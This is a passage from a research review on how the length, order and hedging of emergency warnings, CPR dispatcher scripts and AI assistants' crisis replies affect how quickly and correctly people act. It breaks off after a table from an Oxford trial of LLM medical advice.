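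The rule does little harm as a drafting exercise, since 27 words are enough for one urgent instruction and a reason. It is a poor limit for a whole reply because it would leave too little room for advice on what to do if things get worse and for the details people need to reach help. Covello's recommended order of compassion, then conviction, then optimism is also doubtful in a medical emergency. Experiments that vary the length of public alerts are a much better guide to how much information people can use.

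### Constriction and time in a suicidal crisis

The US psychologist Edwin Shneidman argued that suicidal thinking becomes constricted, so that the person sees fewer and fewer options until death seems the only way out. If he was right, a suicidal reader might immediately dismiss most of the suggestions in a list of eight, so the longer reply would add few options they would consider.

Clinicians find the idea persuasive, but direct tests are scarce. *Real-Time Monitoring of Non-linear Suicidal Dynamics* followed one patient with daily questionnaires and attributes part of her difficulty in the days before an attempt to "cognitive restriction", but this is a clinical interpretation of a single case. *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) provides somewhat better evidence from interviews with 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck within three days of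 a suicide attempt. When asked what they had thought about beforehand, the patients most often described looking back on their lives or thinking of their partner or family. Only one reported thoughts about solving a problem.

In the same interviews, 39 of the 82 patients (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. Sixty-one (74.4%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the decision and the attempt. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

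Other studies have found similar results. Deisenhammer and colleagues cite research on young women in China, 40% of whom had considered harming themselves for ten minutes or less. A later study, which the news site ScienceAlert reported, found that most intervals were either under five minutes or over three hours.

Someone with ten minutes would spend about an eighth of that time reading the median reply in *DistressBench*, and almost a third reading the most verbose model's median reply. Typing takes more time, and the person may not open the assistant until several minutes have passed.

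These figures don't show that long replies lead to deaths. They come from survivors' memories, and the Innsbruck interviews date from 2004 and 2005, long before AI assistants were available to write to. People who write to one may mostly belong to the slower group. That group is not safer, since patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent.

Time spent reading may also help a person who is suicidal. Deisenhammer and colleagues suggest that contact with someone familiar and trustworthy can distract a person from suicidal thoughts until the worst has passed, and a long exchange with an assistant might conceivably do the same. During a heart attack, time spent reading delays help and has no comparable benefit.

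Between the first thought of suicide and the attempt, 63 of the 82 patients had contact with another person, usually by telephone and usually with a partner, relative or friend, but rarely with a professional. A suggestion to ring a particular friend may therefore suit some readers better than a hotline. The contact did not prevent any of these attempts, but the study did not include people whom a call had stopped.

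Suicidal people's states of mind also vary. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of the 15 people interviewed after a suicide attempt described a sudden decision. Eleven felt anxious, sad and stressed after making it, but two felt relief, and five described numbness or other signs of detachment. Participants in *Correlates of Process of Suicide Attempt and Perception of Its Prevention* reported little sadness during the attempt and felt in control of their emotions. Some of the Innsbruck patients thought they might not have gone ahead had they been sober. A short instruction at the top of the screen probably helps a reader who is panicking or drunk. Someone calm and resolved may read all 700 words easily and remain unmoved. For that person, the order of the sentences will matter less than whether the reply gives a reason to wait.

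## Do shorter emergency alerts make people act sooner?

Experiments on emergency alerts provide little evidence that shorter messages get people to safety faster. People who read longer alerts generally understood the danger better and felt more able to decide what to do, and in some experiments they were less inclined to look for confirmation before acting. However, the researchers mostly asked people what they would do. They also compared very short messages with messages almost as long as an ordinary assistant's reply, and tested few lengths in between.

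### What a complete alert contains

Since 2012, US authorities have sent Wireless Emergency Alerts to mobile phones in threatened areas. The limit was 90 characters (about 15 words) until May 2019, when the Federal Communications Commission raised it to 360 (about 60 words), as Doermann (2019) notes in a master's thesis. Researchers have also tested messages of 140 characters (about 23 words), Twitter's old limit, and of 1,380 (about 230 words), which fit the older Emergency Alert System. These word counts assume six characters a word, including the space. Even a "long" alert of 360 characters is less than a fifth as long as the median reply in *DistressBench*.

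Most of this research relies on the Warning Response Model, which Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen set out in 1990. People usually start by assuming that they are safe, and a warning has to overcome that assumption. They have to understand the warning, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. Meanwhile they look for confirmation, which is known as milling.

Milling, or checking a warning before acting on it, can be reasonable. In January 2018, an alert told people in Hawaii that a missile was coming. Most turned to social media or news outlets to check, according to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*. The alert was false, but confirmation took 38 minutes to arrive.

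The model asks for five contents in every alert:

- source, meaning who is sending the warning;
- hazard, meaning what is happening and what it could do to people;
- location, meaning which places are in danger;
- guidance, meaning what to do and how to do it;
- time, meaning when to start and how long there is.

*Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018) adds that the wording should be specific, clear and consistent, and should convey certainty even when officials don't know exactly what will happen. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,080 alerts from 2012 to 2022 and found all five contents in only 8.5% of them. Alerts of 360 characters were more often complete than alerts of 90. Assistants' replies to people in crisis also leave out information those people need.

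### Longer alerts against shorter ones

*Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest effect of length. In a California laboratory, 155 people each read one of four alerts about an invented radiological emergency. One was in the standard 90-character format, and the others were rewritten versions of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters. Participants then rated their reactions on six-point scales, and the researchers counted how many scored above the overall median.

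| Alert | High understanding and belief | High personalising | High intention to mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Rewritten, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Rewritten, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Rewritten, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

Compared with the standard alert, the longest one had moderate to large standardised effects (0.42 on understanding and belief, 0.25 on personalising and −0.35 on milling). With only about 39 people per alert, the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Lengthening the alert from 15 words to 23 brought no consistent gain.

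Interviews and focus groups in Denver suggest why the short versions did badly. These alerts told people to "take shelter now", but several participants didn't know what shelter meant or whether their own house counted. One thought many people would drive around looking for a shelter. A three-word instruction is enough only for people who already know how to follow it. Bean and colleagues think there is nothing special about 1,380 characters, and that people need enough detail to know exactly which steps to take.

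In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) also found that longer messages made people less inclined to mill, meaning to search for and confirm information. They conclude that longer messages shorten the delay before people respond, but they measured only intended milling. The same six researchers wrote the 2014 report, so the two publications are not fully independent evidence.

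Longer alerts may do less to prevent milling when people already have a clear idea of the danger. In three online experiments with 767 people in total, Bean and colleagues tested alerts about radiation, a gunman in a shopping mall and a tsunami. The share of people with a high intention to mill was 67% at 90 characters and 51% at 1,380 for radiation, 53% and 52% for the gunman, and 52% and 48% for the tsunami. Each experiment tested only one length, so comparisons between lengths are loose. Understanding, belief and readiness to decide were higher with the long alert for all three dangers.

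The tsunami study by Sutton and colleagues is more relevant to long replies, because its messages differ in where the urgent action appears as well as in length. The researchers asked 401 people, nearly all from California, to imagine that they were on holiday alone on the coast when a message arrived. Each person saw one of four versions. The original was a real National Weather Service bulletin from 2011. The revised version named the towns at risk, described what the waves could do and gave more specific instructions. The researchers also split the revised text into a series of eleven short messages, and wrote a 140-character version that included all five contents. The ratings below run from 1 to 6, and the word counts are approximate.

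| Version | Words | Understanding | Help in deciding | Would act before confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bulletin | 390 | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.47 |
| Revised | 300 | 4.95 | 5.06 | 4.70 |
| Revised, in eleven parts | 250 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 4.71 |
| 140 characters | 23 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 4.32 |

The shortest message scored lowest on all three measures. Readers of the revised version scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on understanding than readers of the short one, and about 0.5 higher on deciding. Across all four versions, though, the choice of message explained only 5% of the variation in understanding and about 3% in deciding. The differences in willingness to act before confirming could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so this study does not confirm that longer messages reduce milling. Readers of the revised message thought they had less time before they needed to start acting, an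 average of 126 minutes against 174, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

The word "evacuate" comes fifth in the short message, while the instruction to get to high ground starts at about word 150 of the revised one, after some 38 seconds of reading. The two messages differ in much the same way as the short Reply B and the long Reply A in the chest-pain example, and the longer message did better. This result seriously challenges the view that brevity and an early instruction are enough.

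But people who have agreed to answer a questionnaire about a message have good reason to read it to the end. The experiment shows how well a message works once someone has read it, and in that case putting the instruction late does little harm. One of the Denver participants objected that nobody would read a whole paragraph while panicking about a nuclear explosion. Emergency managers in the same project agreed that only the 1,380-character message contained enough information, but they preferred 140 characters because they expected people not to read more. These experiments can't show whether people would read a longer alert in a real emergency.

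The original bulletin also suggests that length alone does not help. It was the longest of the four and did somewhat worse than the revised version, although the differences were not statistically significant. Much of the extra text gave the earthquake's coordinates and wave-gauge readings, which are of little use to someone deciding whether to leave a beach.

### Which contents matter, and in what order

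In another experiment, Bean and colleagues gave 468 people a 1,380-character alert, either complete or without its source, hazard, location, time or guidance. Removing the guidance reduced the share of readers who scored high on understanding what to do from 52% to 17%, and raised the share with a high intention to mill, or seek more information before acting, from 46% to 66%. Removing the hazard description reduced the share who scored high on understanding the risk from 55% to 33%, and the share who scored high on personalising it, or seeing it as relevant to them, from 50% to 33%. Removing the source, location or time did no comparable damage.

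Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, in *Content Mapping*, have since tested the same idea on two hazards, a wildfire and a chemical release, with seven versions of the message. They found that the effect of leaving something out depended on what was left out and on the hazard, so it is risky to pick two types of content from the 2014 experiment and treat the rest as unnecessary in every emergency.

The evidence on order is much weaker. Bean and colleagues tested six orders of a 90-character alert on 218 people. The usual order was hazard, location, time, guidance, source. The best-scoring order was source, guidance, hazard, location, time. With that order, 57% of people had high understanding, belief and readiness to decide, compared with 48% for the usual order, and 60% had high personalising, compared with 48%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and milling hardly changed. The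 two versions that opened with the guidance scored 44% and 43% on understanding, slightly below the usual order. With roughly 36 people per version, these differences may be noise, and in a 15-word alert readers reach the guidance quickly wherever it appears. The results don't show that guidance must come first.

The order of information seemed to matter more in long messages, and in a different way. When focus groups read a 1,380-character alert that put the guidance before the hazard, many participants were confused because they were reading detailed instructions without knowing what had happened. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that messages of this length give the source, hazard, guidance, location and time, in that order. This suggests that a reply to someone in danger should briefly name the danger and then say what to do. For example, in "This could be a heart attack. Call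 an ambulance now", naming the danger first delays the instruction by about a second and a half.

### Complete alerts from ready-made parts

Writing a complete alert under pressure is difficult, so Sutton and two colleagues compiled *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), which gives alert writers standard sentences about what each of 48 hazards can do and how people should respond. The writer fills in a template that gives the source, hazard, location, time, impact and guidance, in that order.

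*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared lexicon alerts with complete and incomplete alerts in the style authorities now use, across five hazards including a blackout and a chemical release. The lexicon alerts did best on understanding, belief and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can carry out the action). A set of slides, *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025), reports that the participants were 973 people from New York City. It also reports that the alerts did not differ on personalising, deciding or looking for information, which are arguably closer to action than understanding is. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities, the lexicon alerts again outperformed the current style.

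Length can't explain these results, at least for Sutton's example of a police incident, because the three alerts are all 31 to 34 words long. But one alert tells people to stay inside and lock their doors, while the other two tell them to avoid the area, so the experiment compares different advice as well as different degrees of completeness. It still shows that about 33 words can hold all five contents. The first instruction in the lexicon alert starts at word 18, which a reader reaches in about four seconds, so a complete message doesn't have to make people wait long to learn what to do.

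### When readers have only seconds

Longer messages are hardest to justify in earthquake warnings. ShakeAlert, the US early-warning system, gives people at most about 90 seconds' warning before they feel shaking, and often less. A 60-word alert takes 15 seconds to read. Sutton and Wood (2022), in *Testing the Effects of Increased Message Specificity for Earthquake Early Warning*, ran six online experiments with 2,401 adults in California, Oregon and Washington to find out whether these alerts should contain more information.

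Adding the reader's distance from the epicentre raised average understanding from 3.79 to 4.04 on a five-point scale, and ability to decide from 3.66 to 4.04. It made no difference to how soon people said they would act. On a scale from 1 (take protective action immediately) to 4 (ignore the message), the average was 1.41 without the distance and 1.43 with it. Most people already intended to act at once, so a better message could do little to speed them up. Extra text about the hazard, its impact or the guidance barely changed understanding and slightly raised ability to decide. Participants preferred messages with maps even though those messages had worse outcomes, which is a reason not to choose a format by asking readers what they like.

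One of these experiments comes close to testing hedging. It compared a message that ended "Protect yourself" with a weaker one that ended "Be aware". In the version that focus groups saw, the weaker message also said that shaking "may occur", while still telling people to drop, cover and hold on. Average understanding was 3.52 for the weaker message and 3.77 for the firmer one, and ability to decide was 3.64 and 3.87. Intended delay was nearly the same. People in the focus groups found the "be aware" message confusing and frustrating. Its designers meant it for places far from the epicentre, where milder wording would be accurate, but readers had trouble combining a mild assessment with an urgent instruction. A reply such as "It may be nothing, but you might want to call an ambulance" could cause the same difficulty.

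Few people who write to an assistant have as little time as those who receive an earthquake alert, since typing a question usually takes longer than the interval between the alert and the shaking. Most have time to read a complete opening of 30 to 60 words, but another 250 words before the instruction would be harder to justify.

### From alerts to assistants' replies

The case for completeness also applies well to AI assistants' replies, though some of the five contents change. A daughter who has just described her father's chest pain knows where he is and chose the source herself, but she may not know that the symptoms could mean a heart attack or that she should call an ambulance before trying anything else. She may also need practical details, such as what to tell the dispatcher. Someone told to ring a crisis line needs the number, and perhaps some idea of what will happen when a person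 answers. "Seek support" is as vague as "take shelter", and is likely to make a reader look for more information.

Much of the revised 300-word tsunami message is about one action, getting to high ground, and why and how to do it. It suggests an upper floor only for people who can't reach high ground. Many long assistant replies, however, list several actions without ranking them. The alert experiments didn't test messages of that kind, so their results don't justify such replies. The experiments also didn't compare 120 words with 300, which is the choice a developer would more often face. Sutton and colleagues say future research should look for the best length between the two extremes.

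An alert also has to answer questions in advance because recipients cannot reply to it, whereas someone chatting with an assistant can ask what "shelter" means. An assistant could therefore send a short first message and leave the rest for the next turn. The tsunami text in eleven parts offers modest support for this, since readers understood it about as well as the single long version. But a frightened person may not think of the right question, so the first message must still contain enough to act on.

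An alert must also persuade many strangers that it applies to them. After a flood in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013, 29% of the recipients Bean and colleagues surveyed thought it unlikely that the first alert had been meant for them. An assistant has an advantage because it can refer to the symptoms or threats the user has just described.

The certainty of official alerts is harder to carry over to an assistant's replies. Officials who send a tsunami warning usually know that there has been an earthquake and can measure the waves, but an assistant has only the user's description. If it always sounded as certain as an official alert, it would sometimes be confidently wrong. It can still be firm about what to do while admitting that it doesn't know the cause, since calling an ambulance may be right even if a user's pain turns out to be harmless.

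The greatest weakness of this research is that people's ratings of a message poorly predict what they do. Bean and colleagues checked this in Boulder by telephoning 496 alert recipients the following year to ask how they had responded. People who had understood the alert, believed it and felt able to decide what to do tended to start avoiding flooded areas sooner, but the correlation was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in delay. Recipients probably remembered the timing imprecisely, which would weaken any correlation. Those who remembered receiving a message with a link to more information began avoiding flooded areas after an average of 112 minutes, compared with 298 minutes for those who didn't. The links weren't randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the difference. Still, the difference suggests that giving people one trusted place to check need not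 delay them and may prompt some to act sooner.

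## What does extra information do to a warning or a medical instruction?

Extra words can strengthen or weaken a warning. Experiments on drug advertisements, hospital ratings, warning signs and emergency calls suggest that it usually helps to explain the danger and how to carry out the advised action. Adding weaker items to the same list, extra options or preliminary steps usually makes the message less effective. Most of the effects are modest, though, and few of the participants had any reason to be frightened.

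### How minor items dilute serious ones

The US Food and Drug Administration requires advertisements for prescription drugs to list the most frequent side effects as well as the severe ones, so a commercial may mention dry mouth alongside stroke. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, tested whether listing minor side effects makes a drug seem safer. In one experiment, 804 Americans listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe overall, although both versions listed the same serious ones.

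Psychologists call this dilution, and it appeared again with printed material about three other drugs. For Abilify, participants read a one-page table of benefits and harms, and removing the minor harms raised the average severity rating from 5.33 to 5.74. Across the experiments, the average difference was 0.285 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, someone who saw only the serious effects would give a higher severity rating than someone who saw the full list about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

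Inattention doesn't explain the result, because people who heard the full commercial remembered more of the serious side effects (3.18 on average, against 2.78). Sivanathan and Kakkar think that people average the items in a list when they ought to add them up:

perceived severity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where s is the severity of each item and w is the weight the reader gives it. Take two side effects with a severity of 9, which average 9. Add two more with a severity of 2 and equal weight, and the average falls to 5.5, even though the drug now has more wrong with it.

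If the reader gives each serious effect five times the weight of a minor one, the average falls only to 7.8. Sivanathan and Kakkar tried to get readers to weigh the effects this way by printing the serious ones in large, bold red type and the minor ones in smaller black type. Readers then judged the drug as severely as people who had seen only the serious effects. Moving the minor effects from first to last changed the average rating only from 5.62 to 5.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

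An assistant's reply might likewise list heart attack beside heartburn and a pulled muscle, and a worried daughter might average their severity and decide that getting help can wait. If dilution works there as it does in advertisements, putting heart attack at the top of the list won't prevent it, but visual emphasis might. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were judging a drug, not deciding whether to phone for help, and the longer lists made the drugs more attractive only indirectly, by lowering severity ratings.

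### Choosing among more facts

Extra facts can also make a choice harder. In three experiments, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006; published in 2007 as *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*) had 303 adults of working age choose between hospitals. People who received less information understood the cost and quality figures better and more often chose a higher-quality hospital. People also chose better when only the most important measure was made easier to evaluate, and when higher numbers always meant better. The benefits were greatest for people who were less able to understand and use numbers.

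A larger Dutch experiment found almost no such effect. Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, showed 414 people either 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. In every group, between 97% and 99% chose the best hospital. Comprehension was slightly worse with seven facts than with three, but not clearly worse with 11 or 15. Age and literacy mattered more than the number of facts.

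The two results are compatible. In the American experiments, the best hospital was also the most expensive, so people had to weigh quality against price, and some of the extra facts concerned neither. In the Dutch experiment, one hospital was at least as good as the others on the measures shown, so readers could answer correctly while ignoring most of the table. The Dutch participants were also unusually literate and could look back at the table while answering. Extra information seems to do harm mainly when it points to different choices, as the competing steps in ChatGPT's reply to the dizzy user did.

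People don't necessarily notice when extra information reduces their understanding. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett observe in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* that people can use only a limited number of variables in a decision but often ask for more information when given the choice. The Dutch participants who saw seven facts rated the information more useful than those who saw three did, but understood it slightly less well.

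### When the order matters

The case for putting a warning first is stronger when people act as they read. In laboratory experiments that Wogalter and colleagues published in 1987, people followed written instructions for a chemistry task. They were more likely to wear protective equipment when the warning to do so came before the instructions than when it came after them. Someone who starts at step one may finish the dangerous part before reaching a warning at the end.

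Order probably made no clear difference in the drug experiment, or in the tests of short emergency alerts, because participants took in the whole message before making a judgement. A person in trouble may act before reading to the end. If the first line of a reply suggests sitting down with a glass of water, the daughter may go and fetch the water before she reads the advice to call an ambulance.

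### What shorter telephone instructions gain and lose

Ambulance dispatchers face almost the same problem as AI assistants. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to talk an untrained, often terrified caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing hard and fast on the patient's chest. Researchers have rewritten dispatchers' scripts and measured what callers then do, which is better evidence than a rating of a message. But nearly all the trials used volunteers and a manikin, so the urgency wasn't real.

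*Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2019) reviews 42 studies, including several trials of shorter or longer scripts. The figures below are averages or medians, with the result for the original script first.

| Change to the script | Seconds to first compression | Depth of compressions | Hands in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
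| Simplified wording (2007 trial, 117 people) | 79 to 61 | 30 to 36 mm | 84% to 35% |
| Simplified wording (2014 trial, 75 people) | 123 to 99 | 25 to 32 mm | 86% to 63% |
| Rescue breaths removed (59 people) | 245 to 184 | not given | 38% to 14% |
| Instruction to undress the patient removed (99 people) | 109 to 79 | 41 to 40 mm | not given |
| Speakerphone, clearing of obstacles and continuous coaching added (95 people) | 84 to 144 | 48 to 47 mm | 99.7% to 100% |

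With the simplified scripts, people started about 20 seconds sooner and pressed deeper, but more of them put their hands in the wrong place, probably because the shorter scripts gave less detail about hand placement. Even the deeper compressions fell short of the 50 to 60 mm recommended in the American Heart Association's 2015 guidelines. Removing the instruction to undress the patient saved half a minute without measurably worsening the depth or speed of compressions.

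Part of the improvement in depth came from the wording rather than from brevity. An analysis of data from two of the simulation trials compared "push down firmly 2 inches" with "push as hard as you can", which is one word longer. With the longer instruction, average depth rose from 30 to 36 mm, and the share of compressions that were deep enough rose from 1% to 32%. A caller can't measure two inches on someone's chest but can push as hard as possible. In a trial with a child manikin, however, fewer people let the chest rise fully between compressions when told to push as hard as they could (53%, against 75% with the measured instruction).

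A few words can restore correct hand position. In one small trial, dispatchers told callers to use the patient's arm and nipple line as guides. None of those callers pressed on the abdomen, compared with 28% of callers who heard the standard instruction. A Danish trial with 125 people changed the instructions on hand position, depth and rate together. With the new protocol, 61% of callers placed their hands correctly, compared with 23% with the old one. The new group also pressed deeper and started seven seconds sooner, but paused more often.

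Emphasis is less reliable. An Austrian team had dispatchers repeat the compression depth instruction every 20 seconds, stress that it was "very important", or do both. Average depth was 43 mm with the plain instruction and between 20 and 32 mm with the other three versions. Each group had only eight people, so the difference may be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues class the quality as similar, but there is no sign that repeating or stressing the instruction helped.

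Giving no instructions would be worse than any of these scripts. In a German trial, people with no instructions began compressions after 25 seconds on average, compared with 55 seconds for people whom a dispatcher guided through compressions alone and 101 seconds for those who also had to give breaths. But over the whole test, the manikin went without compressions for 273 seconds in the uninstructed group, 240 seconds with full guidance and only 100 seconds with the compression-only script, which covered a single action and kept people doing it. Giving breaths interrupts compressions, which explains part of the 240 seconds.

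The trial that added speakerphone instructions and continuous coaching had a similar result. Callers started a minute later but delivered more compressions in total, 1,000 against 870, because they paused for only 12 seconds while the others paused for 64. It is debatable whether this is better for a real patient, since the lost minute comes at the start.

*Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026) is the newest trial and the most direct test of reducing the burden on the caller. It gave 42 Thai students without CPR training either the national 21-step script or a 16-step version with one action per prompt and a few words of encouragement. Of the students given the shorter script, 90.5% recognised the cardiac arrest within 60 seconds, compared with 47.6% of those given the national script, and they reported less mental effort. They also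 began compressions sooner (a median of 188 seconds against 260), but this difference was not statistically significant in such a small trial. Nobody in either group reached a compression depth of 5 cm.

Tippayanate and colleagues removed the step of checking the address. That made sense in a simulation of CPR, but in a real call the ambulance needs the address. A script can therefore improve on every measure in a trial and still lack something essential that the trial doesn't measure. An editor who shortens an assistant's replies could also cut something essential for the same reason.

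There is less evidence from real emergencies. *Time delays and capability of elderly to activate speaker function* cites a study of 519 real cardiac arrest calls in which the first compression came after four minutes on average, even though the script no longer included a pulse check or mouth-to-mouth breathing. A saving of 20 seconds is small compared with that delay. The same article cites a measurement in which the instructions took 165 seconds to deliver with breathing included and 79 seconds for compressions alone.

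*Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024) found too little high-quality clinical research to say how well any of these interventions works, but it describes two relevant studies of real calls. Callers began compressions sooner after one service replaced "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" with "push hard and fast". In Australia, callers agreed to perform CPR more often when the dispatcher told them "we are going to do CPR" than when the dispatcher asked "do you want to do CPR?". Dispatchers may have chosen the question for callers who already sounded reluctant, so the wording may not be the whole cause, but the study suggests that phrasing an instruction as a question makes it easier for a frightened person to decline.

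A dispatcher can also hold back the next step until the caller has finished the current one. Most of the Thai students stopped compressions whenever the dispatcher paused, so an assistant that sends its steps one at a time must give the reader something to keep doing while it waits for an answer.

### Explanations that make a warning work

*Expository Warnings in Public Recreation and Tourism Spaces* (Towner, 2019) argues that a short command can fail because it names neither the danger nor the behaviour that leads to it. It uses the case of a two-year-old boy killed by an alligator at a Disney resort in Florida in 2016. He was standing at the edge of the water, no more than ankle deep, near a sign that told visitors not to swim. Few parents would think that sign applied to a child filling a bucket at the water's edge.

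Towner tested the argument with the wording of two real signs about bison in Yellowstone National Park. The short one told people not to approach wildlife, and the long one described how large, fast and unpredictable bison are. Of the 291 people whose answers he analysed, 20% of those who read the long version applied the warning to a specific situation or action, compared with 8% of those who read the short one. Readers of the short version more often just repeated its words (25% against 9%). About two-thirds of each group gave a reasonable paraphrase, so the longer text improved understanding for a minority. Participants answered an online survey with the sign still in front of them, and a good answer doesn't guarantee that a visitor would keep away from a real bison.

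The long sign was still short compared with an assistant's usual reply. According to Towner, hikers could read it in the 10 to 15 seconds they spend on a trailside sign. Explaining one danger at greater length is also different from adding more dangers. Towner cites research in which people paid less attention to each message, and remembered less, when a sign carried more than two messages.

In *Gaming Tasks as a Method for Studying the Impact of Warning Messages*, Haddad, Sauer and colleagues (2020) measured the behaviour of 35 men playing a shopping game. The men gained points for visiting safe websites and lost points for visiting ones with malicious software. Before each round they saw a warning, which sometimes spelled out the consequences of ignoring it. The explicit warnings reduced the odds of visiting a site by about 20%. Whether a warning opened with "stop", "hazard" or "warning"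 made no detectable difference.

Half of the warnings also carried a picture of stern eyes, because earlier research suggested that people behave better when they feel watched. The picture had nothing to do with malicious software, and participants found the warnings that carried it less believable (4.65 against 5.68 on an eight-point scale). They also said they would be less likely to comply, but the picture didn't change their choices in the game.

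Specific instructions also seem to work better than general ones. Towner cites a 1994 study by Frantz in which "wear rubber gloves and protective glasses" was more effective than advice to avoid contact with eyes and skin. The specific version states a physical action to take and is about the same length.

### What plain-language standards require

Public health agencies have turned findings like these into rules. The Clear Communication Index, a checklist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has 20 scored items for health materials. A document earns points for having one main message, putting it at the top and making it stand out visually. It needs at least one call to action, in the active voice and in words its audience uses. If it recommends a behaviour, it should explain why the behaviour matters and how to do it. The pass mark is 90 out of 100.

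The CDC tested the index with an online survey, in which readers rated revised materials above the originals on nine of ten questions. This supports the index as a whole but can't show which items raised the ratings, and ratings are a weak guide to behaviour. Some of the rules have better support from other studies. The drug experiments with red type and the hospital experiments with a highlighted measure both support visual emphasis, and the chemistry experiments support early placement. Towner can cite little more than a technical writer's advice in support of the active voice.

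Two features of the index limit its use for crisis replies. It requires at least one call to action but sets no maximum, so a reply with five unranked suggestions could still earn the point. It also scores clarity but not correctness, so a reply that told someone having a heart attack to "see your doctor this week" would score well if the instruction were in bold at the top of the page with a good explanation.

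### Warnings that come too often

Earlier warnings can also weaken the effect of a new one. Hospital staff who hear many alarms that require no action tend to respond more slowly, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Towner notes a related effect outside hospitals, where people who have met a hazard before without being harmed may doubt or fail to notice a warning about it.

Someone who regularly asks an assistant about minor symptoms could learn the same lesson. In the CARE-Bench tests, models without the brevity instruction recommended urgent care in 72.9% of the cases that needed it and 12.3% of those that didn't. If, for illustration, one health question in 100 were an emergency, the models would give about 0.7 correct urgent recommendations and 12.2 needless ones per 100 questions, so about one in 18 would be right. With the instruction, the rates were 75.8% and 8.0%, so under the same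 assumption about one urgent recommendation in 11 would be right.

Repeated warnings don't always lose their force. Haddad and colleagues cite a study of 25.4 million browser security warnings, in which some warnings stopped up to 70% of visits to unsafe websites, although most web users have seen such warnings before. Design evidently matters, and so does interrupting what the person is doing, as a browser warning does. People can easily learn to skip a sentence about emergency services at the end of every reply, because it doesn't interrupt them.

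### Is relevance the right test?

Relevant reasons may help, and unrelated additions may hurt. The bison sign, the explicit warnings about malicious software and the picture of eyes fit this rule, as does the tsunami bulletin that gave the earthquake's coordinates to people who needed to leave a beach.

But several results contradict it. Dry mouth is a relevant side effect, but listing it made a drug seem less dangerous. Undressing the patient is relevant to CPR, but the instruction to do so took 30 seconds and had no measured benefit. The Dutch readers coped well with a dozen extra facts, even though some were of little use for choosing a surgeon.

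How the added information relates to the one action the reader should take matters more. A reason to act, or a detail that makes the action possible, is generally worth including, as the guidance on hand position was. Additions tend to do harm when they give the reader a milder item to average with the serious ones, another option to weigh or a task to finish first. The coached callers are a partial exception. The preliminary steps delayed their start, but they then paused far less and gave more compressions in total, though not deeper ones. That suggests a further distinction between emergencies in which the first minute is decisive and those in which the person must keep something up for a long time.

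For the daughter whose father has chest pain, "pressure with sweating can mean a heart attack" is a reason to call, and "unlock the front door while you wait" is something she can do after calling. "It could also be heartburn" is true and relevant, but of the three sentences it is the most likely to keep her from calling. No experiment has measured how much a list of harmless explanations lowers a reader's sense of danger in that situation. The drug studies suggest the effect is small for any one reader, but it would recur in every conversation where an assistant adds such a list.

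## What do people take from long or hedged AI answers?

People who ask an AI assistant about a medical problem often don't pick up the correct information it gives them. Longer answers make readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges make readers more doubtful, which helps when the answer is wrong but may waste time when it is right. Most of this evidence comes from calm volunteers who answered medical or trivia questions. None of the researchers tested long and short versions of the same crisis reply, or moved the urgent instruction from the end to the beginning.

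### Correct suggestions that people leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that traced how correct information gets lost between a model and its user. (This is a different team from the Bean and colleagues who tested phone alerts.) The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache while at the cinema with friends.

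Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models or to a control group. Members of the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios, and the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

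| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation | Relevant condition in the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

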